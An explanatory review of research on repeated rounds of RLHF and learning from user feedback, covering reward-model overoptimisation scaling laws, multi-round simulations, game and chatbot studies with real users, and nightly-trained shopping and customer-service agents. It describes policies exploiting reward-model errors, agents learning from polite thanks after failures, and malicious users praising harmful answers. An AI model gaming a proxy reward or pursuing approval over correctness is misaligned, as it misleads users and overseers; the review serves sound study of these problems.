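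Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after testing up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less secure. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small changes. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that it also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 win rates serve as the gold reward, though a simple quadratic in d fitted those results about equally well.

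The gold reward falls behind partly because of noise. A reward model overrates some answers by chance, so selecting the highest-scoring answer partly selects for overrated ones. Under Gao and colleagues' assumptions, this noise slows the rise in gold reward but does not reverse it. They attribute most of the reversal to answers outside the annotated distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra words stop helping.

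Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were little better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early and did not produce a higher gold reward for the same distance, though Gao and colleagues say this may depend on their training settings.

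### The predicted gain from more rounds

Gao and colleagues did not run a second round, but they used the reinforcement learning curve to predict the effect of several. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal steps, and developers train a new reward model before each step. Each step adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the total is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The benefit of k rounds over a single round is therefore βd log k. A second round adds 0.69βd, a third adds 0.41βd, and a fourth adds 0.29βd. A tenth adds only 0.11βd.

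This calculation keeps the total distance fixed. If developers instead let every round move the model as far as the first did, the same assumptions imply that each round adds the same amount of gold reward. That would support the popular claim that models improve steadily with feedback, but it requires α and β to stay the same in every round and distances to add up across rounds. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds and called for experiments to check the assumptions.

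### Four rounds in practice

Wolf and colleagues ran such an experiment with a policy of 410 million parameters and instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for simulating human feedback. In each of four rounds, the policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters chose the better one. They trained a new reward model, with 70 million or 160 million parameters, on these choices and then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. They scored the policy every 300 steps on 2,000 instructions not used in training. They ran most settings eight times with different random seeds.

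The gold model is much larger than the others so that a small model imitating it will have trouble capturing it fully. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), whose set-up Wolf and colleagues largely follow, human preferences are likewise too complex for a network of limited size to capture fully.

In the best configuration, the gold reward improved each round and moved closer to the proxy reward, but the improvements shrank and began to level off after three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round in every configuration. Average scores also understate the remaining mismatch between the two rewards. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions, the difference grew again in every round once the policy had moved far from its start.

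In this configuration, the policy restarted from the supervised fine-tuned model each round. The fourth policy received as much reinforcement learning as the first, so its higher gold reward came from a better reward model and not from longer training. Only the comparisons accumulated from round to round, and the policy did not build on what earlier policies had learned.

### Which comparisons to keep

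In the first round, the gold reward collapsed to below zero after the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, all three options (using only the newest comparisons, a fixed-size sample from every round, or all comparisons so far) prevented this collapse. Using all the comparisons gave the highest gold reward, particularly at divergences between 50 and 200.

New labels help because they cover the kinds of answers the policy now writes. Suppose the supervised model writes answers of 50 to 150 words, and labelers prefer the longer ones. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and the policy starts writing 500-word answers. More comparisons of the old, short answers would not reveal the mistake. Once labelers compare 500-word answers with 300-word ones and prefer the shorter, the reward model can learn that some answers are too long.

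The example also suggests a reason to keep the old comparisons. A reward model trained only on the newest ones might learn to always favour shorter answers. If the policy then restarts from the supervised model, whose answers are already short, training with this reward model would wrongly make them even shorter.

In the simulation, though, quantity seems to have mattered more than variety. A reward model trained on only the newest comparisons had 1,000 labels, as in the first round, so its advantage over that round shows the value of fresh answers. That result comes from only four seeds. Sampling 1,000 comparisons from across all the rounds did only slightly better. Pooling every round's comparisons supplied 4,000 by the fourth round, and most of the additional benefit probably came from the larger number.

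The simulation didn't include a control with a single round of 4,000 comparisons of the supervised model's answers, so we can't tell how much of the pooled result depended on repeating the cycle. Anthropic's controlled experiment, which used equal numbers of comparisons, suggests that fresh answers account for at least part of it. But the simulation's first round may have been unusually weak, because 1,000 comparisons is below the threshold of about 2,000 that Gao and colleagues found. A developer who starts with a million comparisons might gain much less from the second round.

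The weak KL penalty also makes the first round look worse. At a divergence of 200, Wolf and colleagues' default setting subtracts only 0.02 points of reward. A developer could avoid much of the collapse by strengthening the penalty or stopping earlier, without collecting new labels.

### How to combine reward models

After several rounds, a developer has several reward models, and an answer that one overrates may get a lower score from another. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the models' scores, using the lowest score, and averaging the models' internal weights into a single model. The last option takes less computation because only one model has to score each answer.

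With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these methods was clearly better than using the latest reward model, and none matched pooling the comparisons. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and using the lowest score both came close to pooling by the fourth round. Going from 70 to 160 million parameters is a small step by current standards, so the ranking of these methods could change again with larger reward models.

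### Where to restart the policy

Continuing to train the latest policy, the most intuitive way to repeat RLHF, gave the worst results. The policy overoptimised in the first two rounds and never recovered, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. This contradicts the paper's general statement that the final round was the best for every method. Policies that restarted from the supervised model improved every round, even though Wolf and colleagues chose the comparisons for their reward models in the same way, so the starting point made the difference.

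Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety after long training. Reinforcement learning can do little to improve a policy whose answers are all nearly the same. New labels can correct the reward model, but they can't restore answers that the policy no longer produces.

Wolf and colleagues also tried a compromise, starting each round from a blend of the weights of the last trained policy and the model it had started from. Blended policies improved steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover, and the average stayed below that of policies restarted from the supervised model. Blending worked better with the larger reward model. They did not run enough rounds to test it, but they suggest that blending could eventually match or overtake restarting, because a policy that restarts every round can improve only as much as one round of training allows.

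### Larger and longer simulations in 2026

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the single-round experiment with larger models and asked how the best achievable gold reward depends on the number of comparisons. They start from a simple model. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different answers, so at best a developer can use it to find the best of those answers. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the gain cannot exceed

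σ √(2 log(1 + 2pM))

where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The KL divergence K imposes a separate limit of σ√(2K), and the lower limit applies. Moving the policy further from its start therefore stops helping when K is roughly the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons.

To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached with up to 8,192 answers. With the smallest reward model, a curve based on the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve based on log M explained almost as much, at 99.0%. Both curves flatten as M grows.

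On the square-root curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes by about 10,000. More feedback keeps helping, but each further gain takes many times more of it. All the comparisons came from one fixed policy, so the experiment shows diminishing returns from quantity but doesn't measure how much fresh answers would add.

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) argues that retraining on the policy's own answers can also let the policy exploit a reward model's errors and produce data that reinforces them. The policy determines which answers the next reward model learns from, but standard training ignores this influence. In a small simulation with a known true reward, a policy trained in the standard way first approached the best solution and then drifted away. This was especially likely when the reward model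 was too small to represent the true reward. The reward model trained on only the 50 most recent samples, so the result is more relevant to developers who discard old comparisons than to those who pool them.

Gauthier and colleagues then added a correction for this influence and tested it on a language model with 1 billion parameters over 500 short rounds, with another model as the labeler. On TruthfulQA questions, an automatic judge preferred the corrected version to the standard one in 63% of comparisons, excluding ties. This correction needs the labeler's preferences while the language model is choosing among its answers. A more practical version that doesn't need them won 55%. The comparison shows that standard retraining can be improved, but it doesn't show that the language model became worse over the rounds. The win rates also don't measure how many answers were true.

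Repeated rounds can also fail if good answers share an unwanted trait. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately trained a policy so that its better answers were also biased. They found that iterated RLHF could not fully remove the bias without making the answers worse.

### Limits of simulated labelers

None of these 2026 studies repeats the four-round experiment with human labelers. Wolf and colleagues' policy is also tiny by current standards. They justify its size with Gao and colleagues' finding that a larger policy reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, both larger than the policy in the four-round experiment.

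Unlike human judgements, the simulated labels are also free of noise, because the answer with the higher gold-model score is always labelled as better. Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of noise by making the labels partly random, so that 34% differed from the noise-free ones. The gold reward still followed roughly the same curve, but the fit was slightly worse.

Systematic mistakes are harder to correct. If labelers consistently prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, the reward model learns that preference more precisely as labels are added. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, since labelers may choose answers that only appear to be what they want. The simulation cannot detect such mistakes because the gold model's preferences are correct by definition.

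Wolf and colleagues did not check the policy's answers against an answer key, so accuracy could have risen, stayed the same or fallen while the gold reward rose. The 2,000 test instructions were new to the policy but came from the same dataset as the training instructions, so the results do not show whether the gains would carry over to other kinds of tasks.

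## Small systems that learned from real users round after round

Five studies from 2022 to 2024 trained a system on reactions from real people, instead of the large reward model used in the simulated rounds, and then tested whether it had improved. All five paid their participants, and four recruited them through Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk. The participants were somewhere between annotators and ordinary users, because they had agreed to give feedback but in most of the studies were also trying to get something done with the system's help. The systems had narrow tasks, so a round was cheap enough to repeat and to pair with controls that developers of chat assistants rarely publish.

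### A card game and a shape game

Suhr and Artzi (2022), in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, ran the longest of these experiments, with 11 rounds. Participants played CerealBar, a game in which a leader and a follower move around a shared 3D map and score points by collecting sets of three cards that differ in colour, shape and number. The human leader plans and types instructions for the agent, which plays the follower and can step forward or back, turn left or right, or stop to mark an instruction as finished. At any moment the leader can press a button to rate the agent's behaviour as good or bad. A separate reboot button cancels an instruction that has gone badly wrong.

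To turn button presses into training data, Suhr and Artzi subtracted 0.2 seconds from the time of each press to allow for reaction time, then assigned the press to the action under way at that moment. Only 63% of actions received a rating this way. They gave each unrated action the next rating if one came within eight actions, which raised the figure to 82%. In a hand check of 100 instructions, about 7% of the rewards were wrong.

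Each rated action contributes this term to the training update:

c · r · ∇ log π(a | x, o)

Here a is the action, x the instruction, o what the agent could see and r the reward, which is +1 or −1. Changing the agent's parameters in the direction of the gradient ∇ log π makes the action more likely, and a negative reward reverses that change. The weight c is the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent took it, capped at 1. Suppose the agent turned left with a probability of 50% and the player objected. Once training has cut that probability to 5%, the objection counts a tenth as much. Without this weight, the pressure to make a disliked action ever less likely could grow without limit.

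Suhr and Artzi trained their first agent on 8,790 instructions from recorded games between two people. After each round, they trained a new agent from scratch on those recordings plus all the feedback so far. Over 3,368 games, the share of instructions the agents carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%, and the average game score rose from 3.3 to 5.3.

Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) did not ask users for ratings in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*. In their game, a person and a model both see ten tangrams, abstract shapes that might look like a bat to one person and a letter w to another. Only the person knows which three to five are the targets, and describes them in chat messages while the model selects and deselects shapes. They win if the model has selected exactly the targets within 20 turns.

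A player's next message usually shows whether the model's last move was right. The player may say "good", move on to the next shape, or describe the same one again. After each round, an unmodified copy of the model (Idefics2, which has 8 billion parameters and handles both images and text) labelled each reaction in the conversations as positive or negative. It was not given the targets, but recognising that someone is annoyed is easier than recognising which shape they meant. When people checked the labels, more than 90% of the reactions labelled positive were positive or neutral. The most successful version of the game-playing model was then trained to imitate its own moves that had drawn positive reactions.

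Over six rounds, the share of games won rose from 31% to 82%, and the average game shortened from 8.9 turns to 6.7. Pairs of people won every game. The model's individual moves improved less. The share that exactly matched what another person would have selected after reading the same message rose from 31% to 53%. Players can correct a wrong selection on the next turn, so the 82% measures how well the player and the model did together.

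### Better agents or better players

Players also learn. In CerealBar, instructions that mentioned several cards fell from 6.5% to 3.7% of the total, while those that mentioned exactly one rose from 81.5% to 88.7%. Instructions about several cards are harder to follow, so this change alone could have raised the agent's accuracy.

To test for this, both teams brought back their first agent at the end and randomly assigned players to either that agent or the final one. In CerealBar, players did not know which agent they had.

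| | Card game: instructions correct | Shape game: games won |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, at the start | 66.7% | 31% |
| First agent, redeployed at the end | 70.4% | 33% |
| Final agent, at the end | 83.6% | 82% |

The first agent did slightly better with experienced players, but most of the improvement remained after accounting for this. A fair estimate of the gain is about 13 points in the card game and 49 in the shape game.

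The redeployment rules out practice by the players as the main cause, but it doesn't show whether feedback was better than other new data. Suhr and Artzi tested this in a second experiment, in which one version of the agent learned from feedback and another learned from recordings of the same number of additional games between two people. The two versions were about equally accurate over three rounds, so feedback was roughly as useful per game as the recordings, and it needed only one person per game instead of two.

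Nobody had recorded the correct response to the players' instructions, so Suhr and Artzi had crowdworkers watch replays of 800 instructions per round and judge whether the agent had followed them. The crowdworkers saw only instructions that the agent had finished. Suhr and Artzi counted every rebooted instruction as a failure, using the formula

accuracy = (share of finished instructions judged correct) × (share finished rather than rebooted)

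Players rebooted 15.2% of instructions in the first round and 8.7% in the last. Excluding rebooted instructions, accuracy rose by about 11 points, from about 79% to about 90%. The rest of the 15-point overall gain came from fewer reboots. Counting reboots as failures is reasonable, because players nearly always rebooted after a mistake, and leaving them out would have made the first agent look better than it was. Players might also have become more patient and rebooted less often for the same mistakes. The side-by-side test also controls for this, because the same group of players used both agents.

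### Gains that slowed

Neither agent improved steadily to the end. Accuracy in the card game began to level off after the sixth round. Suhr and Artzi suspect that their model had reached its limits. It was a small network that learned language only from the game.

The model in the shape game stalled in rounds 4 and 5 and then rose from 77% to 82%. With about 330 games per round, the standard error of that rise is about three points, so it may be partly due to chance. In a separate deployment that branched off after round 3, Chen and colleagues gave the model more adjustable parameters. That version kept improving, which suggests that the training set-up caused the stall and that the model could still learn from the players' reactions.

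Steep improvement can simply mean that the first version was poor. In Suhr and Artzi's second experiment, one agent began with about a quarter of the usual recordings and carried out only 34.8% of instructions correctly. Players rated only 2% of its first-round games positively. After five rounds it reached 64.2%, a gain of almost 30 points, but it was still behind where the better-prepared agents had started (70.6%).

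### What the feedback contains

Negative feedback helped in only one of the two games. Suhr and Artzi's agent learned more slowly when they discarded all negative feedback, reaching 76.8% in the fourth round, compared with 81.0% for an agent that used both positive and negative feedback. In the shape game, versions that learned only from positive reactions did best.

Chen and colleagues attribute their result to the number of possible moves. A complaint rules out one move without indicating a better one. If the follower in CerealBar should not have turned left, only four other actions remain. In the shape game, ten shapes allow 1,024 selections, so ruling out one reveals very little. However, the versions in the shape game that used criticism also used different training methods, so criticism may not have been the only reason they did worse.

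Corrections contain more information, because the user provides something better. Xu, Ung and colleagues at Meta compared several kinds of correction in *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022). Crowdworkers chatted with systems that could search the internet, on tasks that other crowdworkers had proposed, such as finding child-friendly resorts in Nassau. They marked each reply as good or bad and, if it was bad, said what had gone wrong. If the search query was poor, they wrote a better one. If the system had overlooked a useful search result, they selected the relevant part. For any other problem, they wrote a better reply.

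The team trained two systems, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, on different parts of this feedback and had crowdworkers talk to the trained versions. The table shows the share of replies the crowdworkers marked as good.

| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Good or bad ratings | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Better final replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to single components | 42.0% | 56.7% |
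| Component corrections and ratings | 47.0% | 59.1% |

The two rows with ratings use Director, a method that gives the model a second output for judging whether each possible next word suits a good reply. The last row therefore reflects both more feedback and a different algorithm.

Training on corrections to individual components, such as the search query, beat training on better final replies by 4.5 points for SeeKeR but only 1.7 for BlenderBot 2. Suppose someone asks about resorts in Nassau and the system searches only for "Nassau". A corrected reply that names two resorts teaches the system to name those resorts, while a corrected query teaches it how to search, which should also help when someone asks about another city.

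The benefit of correcting components depends on whether the system has a separate component to correct. SeeKeR writes out the relevant knowledge from its search results and then writes the reply, so the team could train each step directly. BlenderBot 2 has no explicit knowledge step. After it was trained on component corrections, its search-query errors fell from 12.1% to 8.4% of replies, but errors in using the results rose from 18.6% to 20.8%. Some replies that used to fail because of a bad query may have failed at the next step instead.

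Feedback collected from these small systems may also help larger ones. Meta used the component corrections in training BlenderBot 3, which has 175 billion parameters. Crowdworkers marked 64.8% of its replies as good, compared with 43.0% for OPT, a model of the same size that had seen only a few examples in its prompt. But BlenderBot 3 had also trained on other conversations, so the corrections can't explain the whole difference.

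Written comments are even more flexible. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) hired experienced annotators to read a model's summaries of Reddit posts and describe the most important shortcoming of each. An instruction-following version of GPT-3 then wrote five revisions of each summary in response to the comment and chose the one that seemed to incorporate it best. The team then trained the largest GPT-3 model to imitate the chosen revisions.

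Much of the improvement in the revisions did not depend on the comments. Judges preferred a revision based on a comment to the original summary 63.9% of the time, and a revision written without any comment 59.4% of the time. Choosing the best of five raised the first figure to 69.1%. Since 77% of the comments concerned missing information and only 16% concerned factual accuracy, a higher preference for the revised summaries is weak evidence that they contained fewer errors.

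### Training from scratch or continuing

Scheurer and colleagues extended this method to three rounds of 100 comments each. In the second and third rounds, the comments were about summaries by the newly trained models. The control was a model trained from scratch on the same total number of revisions, all from the first round, so it differed from the repeatedly trained models only in the source of its data and the order of training.

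After three rounds, judges preferred the model that had kept training from round to round over the control 50.9% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred a model trained from scratch on the pooled revisions from all three rounds over the control 55.6% of the time. Each figure has a standard error of 1.9 points, so the pooled result is unlikely to be chance. The 4.7-point difference between the two methods is less certain, because its standard error would be about 2.7 points if the errors were independent.

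Scheurer and colleagues hypothesise that a model trained only on the newest revisions loses some of what it learned in earlier rounds, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Training on revisions from every round at once would avoid this. But forgetting can't explain why pooling the revisions didn't help after two rounds, when the model trained from scratch won only 48.9% of comparisons. The team says the training settings and the amount of data could also have affected the results.

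The choice of control also affected the result. In another comparison, the model with two rounds of feedback won 53.2% of the time against a control that had also trained in two stages, first on 100 first-round revisions and then on another 100. It won only 49.4% of the time against a control trained on all 200 first-round revisions at once. A developer who used only the first control could have concluded that the second round of feedback improved the model, when training on the older data in one go worked just as well.

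One result from the shape game also favours training from scratch each round, as most of Chen and colleagues' versions did. The exceptions used KTO, a method that learns from single outputs labelled good or bad, and continued from the previous round's model. One of these deteriorated in rounds 2 and 3 and began to produce meaningless commands such as "Deselect select". This is only weak evidence against continued training, because the KTO versions also used a different method from the rest. In pilot tests, continuing had worked better for KTO than training from scratch.

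The policy that continued training also did worst in the four-round simulation. Together, these results suggest that developers can't assume a model's improvements will add up just because it keeps training. Keeping the old data seems safer than relying on the old model to retain what it learned. The evidence from real people is thin, though. Scheurer and colleagues, for example, used only a few hundred comments.

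### New instructions, topics and domains

Suhr and Artzi also tested their agents on recorded instructions that people had written for human partners. An agent scored 0 if it ended up with the wrong cards, and otherwise 1/(1 + d), where d is its distance in spaces from the correct stopping place. The average score, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 39.7 for the first agent to a peak of 46.4 in a later round. All of this gain came from games with players, so feedback on the agent's own games also helped it follow instructions written for people.

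But these instructions came from the same game. The study involved only 108 workers, all from places where most people speak English. Suhr and Artzi leave open what would happen if new people joined later. An agent could adapt partly to the wording of its regular players.

In the shape game, the first model had never seen the shapes that players asked it to find, but later models had an advantage. Each round used about 330 sets of ten shapes from a collection of 912, so an average shape came up in three or four games per round. By the end, the model had probably seen nearly all of them. It may have become better at interpreting descriptions in general, or it may have learned what players tend to call particular shapes. Redeploying the first model doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and a final test on new shapes would have been more informative.

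Chen and colleagues' model went from 31% to 82% at their game, MULTIREF, but they write that their models "do not improve their abilities in ways that generalize beyond MULTIREF" and that abilities outside the game probably eroded. They give this as a limitation, not a test result, so the size of the loss is unknown. They kept the original model for reading players' reactions because they expected training on so little data to damage its general knowledge of language.

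Xu and colleagues ran a more direct test on 114 tasks kept out of training. They measured F1, a score for how many words a reply shares with a reference reply. The table shows selected results on familiar and new tasks.

| F1 score | BlenderBot 2, familiar | BlenderBot 2, new | SeeKeR, familiar | SeeKeR, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 14.7 | 15.3 | 18.2 | 20.8 |
| Better final replies | 15.5 | 17.0 | 17.8 | 19.5 |
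| Component corrections | 15.5 | 15.4 | 18.6 | 19.9 |
| Component corrections and ratings | 16.6 | 16.0 | 19.0 | 20.9 |
| The same, with second-round feedback | not tested | not tested | 19.5 | 21.5 |

Scores on the new tasks were higher from the start, so the useful comparison is the change within each column. Component corrections raised BlenderBot 2's score by 0.8 points on familiar tasks but by only 0.1 on new ones. SeeKeR gained 0.4 points on familiar tasks and lost 0.9 on new ones. The kind of feedback that led people to approve of more replies did not reliably raise this score on new tasks.

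F1 is a crude measure, since a reply can be correct without repeating the reference wording. On the new tasks, component corrections improved SeeKeR by another measure. It assigned higher probabilities to the reference replies, even though the replies it wrote shared fewer words with them.

The last row is the study's evidence for repeated feedback. Training on conversations with the improved systems raised SeeKeR's score by 0.5 points on familiar tasks and 0.6 on new ones. However, this second set contained 9,817 training conversations and the first had 5,592, so the gain may have come from having more data. Xu and colleagues compared the two rounds only with automatic scores, so it is unclear whether people would have noticed an improvement.

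Another approach to a new domain is to collect feedback there. In *Continually Improving Extractive QA via Human Feedback*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one that studied overoptimisation, worked with a model that decides whether a Wikipedia passage contains the answer to a question and, if so, marks the words. Crowdworkers asked questions, saw the model's answers and judged them correct, partially correct or wrong. One crowdworker asked where the name St Albans comes from and rated the answer "Alban" partially correct. The full answer would have mentioned that he was the first British saint.

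The main experiment ran for nine rounds of 200 examples each. After every round, the team updated the model with a method similar to Suhr and Artzi's, using separate rewards for choosing the right words and for deciding whether the question had an answer. They measured progress by F1 on a test set and by users' ratings, so the evidence did not depend on approval alone. According to the abstract, the system improved effectively over time from several kinds of starting data.

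Gao, Chen and colleagues tested a change of domain by taking a model trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, and deploying it to people asking about Wikipedia passages. The model adapted to the new questions over several rounds of feedback. Their conference poster also reports that performance suffered when they removed the part of the model that decides whether a question has an answer. The model partly needs to learn from users when to leave a question unanswered, which it can't do if it must always mark some words as the answer.

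This is good evidence that feedback can help a model move into a new domain. But the model received feedback in that domain, so the result doesn't show that the gains would carry over to a domain where nobody had rated any answers.

### Outcomes that people can see

In both games, the person giving feedback knows what should happen. The leader in CerealBar can see which cards the follower picks up, and the player in the shape game knows the targets before typing. Their approval therefore closely tracks correctness, although people still press the wrong button or react too late. Someone asking about a Wikipedia passage doesn't know the answer in advance but can compare the model's answer with the text.

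Conversations about the wider world, such as Xu and colleagues' task about small, hypoallergenic dog breeds, are harder to judge, so the share of replies marked as good measures only approval. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that even their best models made factual errors and contradicted themselves. The gains in the games are much better evidence about tasks such as moving a robot to the right shelf than about medical questions, where a user may not discover a mistake for months.

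The participants also had unusual reasons to give careful feedback. CerealBar players earned bonuses for points and knew that their feedback would train future agents. To enter and stay in the better-paid group, they had to give feedback on more than 75% of instructions. Xu and colleagues warn that asking for detailed corrections might discourage people who are using a system for their own purposes. They suggest that simple ratings or natural comments may suit a public product better, even though corrections to individual components worked better in their experiment.

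Chen and colleagues' method learns from messages that people would send anyway, so it doesn't have to ask them for feedback. But it still depends on what those messages reveal. A player whose model selects the wrong shape has to say so to win the game, whereas someone who receives a false but plausible answer may thank the assistant and leave. Chen and colleagues also warn that malicious users of a public system could deliberately praise harmful answers to teach the model to repeat them.

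## A small agent trained every night on user reactions

The game-playing agents went through at most 11 rounds, with players who could see what had gone wrong. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, repeated the cycle for much longer, training small agents every night on that day's work and following some for a year. Kongsilp simulated the users and so could record both the true outcome of every attempt and the user's reaction to it.

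The agent uses a model with 0.6 billion or 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Each day it attempts 30 tasks, and the user may react to each attempt. A judge then decides which attempts become lessons, and it may wrongly accept a failed one. At night, training adjusts a small add-on to the model, called an adapter, so that the agent imitates that day's lessons and recent earlier ones. Across five experiments, Kongsilp completed 127 runs, most of them 14 days long.

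### Choosing the judge

Most runs took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agent reads a request, searches and buys a product. Its score, from 0 to 100, depends on how well the purchase matches the request in type, features, options and price. Kongsilp regularly tested the agents on 50 requests kept out of training, and did so every morning in the 14-day runs. The first experiment used the 0.6-billion-parameter model to compare four judges and a control with no training. Each had five runs, although one run in the experiment crashed.

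| Judge | Information used | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's score for the purchase | 63.2 |
| User's stated verdict | The kind of reaction the simulated user chose, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27.0 |
| The model itself, with user's words | The same, plus the user's comment | 23.1 |
| None (no training) | None | 14.2 |

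When the agent's work was judged against the true outcome, its score rose from 13 to about 62 in a week and stayed there. Agents that judged their own work reached 55 in the same time, but lost half of that the following week. Adding the user's words to the model's own judgement did not prevent the decline.

A year of training didn't help either. Five agents that judged themselves with the user's words peaked at a score of 52 around day 6, returned to their starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5, with three at zero. A single run judged by the true outcome scored 61 on day 365. Self-judging would have appeared to work in a study that stopped after the first week. Kongsilp also tried four adapter designs, some of which froze what the agent had learned earlier, but scores fell in the second week with all four.

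These runs differed in their retries as well as their judges. When any judge except the true outcome rejected an attempt, the agent tried again, and training also taught it to favour a successful retry over the failed attempt. This extra training could explain part of the decline. Kongsilp did not run a self-judging agent without retries.

The stated verdicts never marked a failure as a success, but they produced at most seven lessons per run in two weeks. Three of those runs reached 54 to 61, and two stayed between 14 and 19. Perfectly accurate feedback was enough for a large gain in some runs, but it was too rare to produce one reliably.

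### Polite reactions to failure

Kongsilp then built a separate model to interpret users' reactions. Its input includes the request and what the user said and did next, but not the agent's work. Its weights stay fixed throughout a run, so nightly training can't change how it interprets reactions. Kongsilp trained the first version on satisfaction labels from real conversations. When a simulated user responded to each outcome with one fixed kind of sentence, four of the five runs using this version scored between 34 and 59 on day 14.

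For the next experiment, Kongsilp wrote a more lifelike user, who might complain, give a vague reply or politely give up. A second version of the reader had learned to copy a larger model's judgements of about 48,000 reactions. Two of its five runs reached 55 and 57. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered.

Each of the three collapsed runs had accepted one to three polite give-ups that night. In one, the shopper asked for men's loafers and the agent bought nothing. The shopper said "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left, and the reader gave the attempt its top score. Training on this attempt teaches the agent to finish without buying anything, which leads to more failures and more polite goodbyes. In the three collapsed runs, at least 96% of lessons were failed attempts.

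The reader's accuracy did not generalise to shopping, which its training data didn't include. In earlier tests on conversations kept out of its training, it mistook only 2.9% of negative reactions for approval. On reactions recorded in the shop, it mistook 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints for approval.

A rough calculation shows why this error rate was so damaging. Before training, the agent bought nothing in about 80% of test attempts, and the simulated user was set to give up in about half of those. A day of 30 attempts would therefore produce about 12 give-ups, and the reader would accept about two of them. Successful purchases were rare at this stage, so there were few good examples to outweigh those two.

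Kongsilp's third version scores a reaction only after checking that it is a clear verdict on the result. This cut the share of give-ups and polite complaints it accepted to 1.0%, but it also recognised only 59% of plain acceptances, down from 70% in the previous version. After two weeks, four of its five runs scored 53 to 60, close to the 63 reached by training with the true outcome. The fifth had fallen to zero after learning from a single give-up on the first night.

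### Clean lessons that stopped working

Kongsilp extended these runs to 60 days, and the four successful agents declined steadily. They scored 36 to 44 on day 30 and 9 to 22 on day 60, about the same as agents that judged themselves. Yet only 2% to 10% of their lessons were failed attempts. The agents judged by the true outcome still averaged 62.

The cause of the decline is unknown. The declining agents received about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for those judged by the true outcome. Kongsilp doubts that this scarcity is the whole explanation, because agents in an earlier experiment kept their gains with even fewer lessons. But that experiment ended on day 14, and these agents began to decline only after that many days, so it doesn't rule out scarcity.

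Repetition could also explain the decline. Each night's training drew on the 150 most recent examples, or about 40 to 50 shopping lessons. An agent with two lessons a day would therefore keep training on the same purchase for about three weeks, compared with two or three days for an agent with 20. Kongsilp proposes limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day to test whether having few lessons causes a decline even when all of them are correct.

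The skill the agents learned was also narrow. Before training, they bought something in 19% of test tasks, and those purchases scored 67 on average. After two weeks of training on the true outcome, they bought something in 99% of tasks, and the purchases averaged 63. Multiplying purchase rate by average score gives overall scores of about 13 and 62, so the whole gain came from completing more purchases. The agents did not choose better products, although their few early purchases may have been for easier requests. Subtler skills might be harder to learn from so few lessons, or might decline differently.

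### Customers who could not see the outcome

In the shop, the simulated user's reaction depended on whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the agent changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer cannot see. Google's Gemini 3 Flash simulated the customer. Agents practised on airline and retail tasks for 30 days and were also tested on telecom tasks, which they never practised. Kongsilp compared two judges, the true outcome and the third version of the reader, with three runs for each judge at each model size.

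Only 20% of the conversations the reader accepted had ended in success. The reader had usually read the customers' reactions correctly, but customers sincerely thanked the agent even after it had used the wrong payment method or missed a detail. A more accurate reader could not fix this, because the customers did not know anything was wrong.

On airline tasks, thanks were a misleading sign of success. Before any training, the reader found clear approval after 30% of failed tasks but only 6% of successful ones. Some of these tasks require the agent to refuse a request, which may explain the reversal, since a customer is more likely to thank an agent that breaks the airline's rules for them than one that refuses.

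| Test tasks completed, day 0 → day 30 | Airline | Retail | Telecom (never practised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B model, true outcome | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% |
| 1.7B model, user reactions | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% |
| 0.6B model, true outcome | 32% → 32% | 5% → 5% | 32% → 12% |
| 0.6B model, user reactions | 35% → 35% | 5% → 5% | 31% → 17% |

The harm from false lessons was clearest on the airline tasks. The larger model lost nearly all its ability on them after learning from user reactions, but not after learning from true outcomes. The smaller model's airline and retail scores did not change with either kind of feedback.

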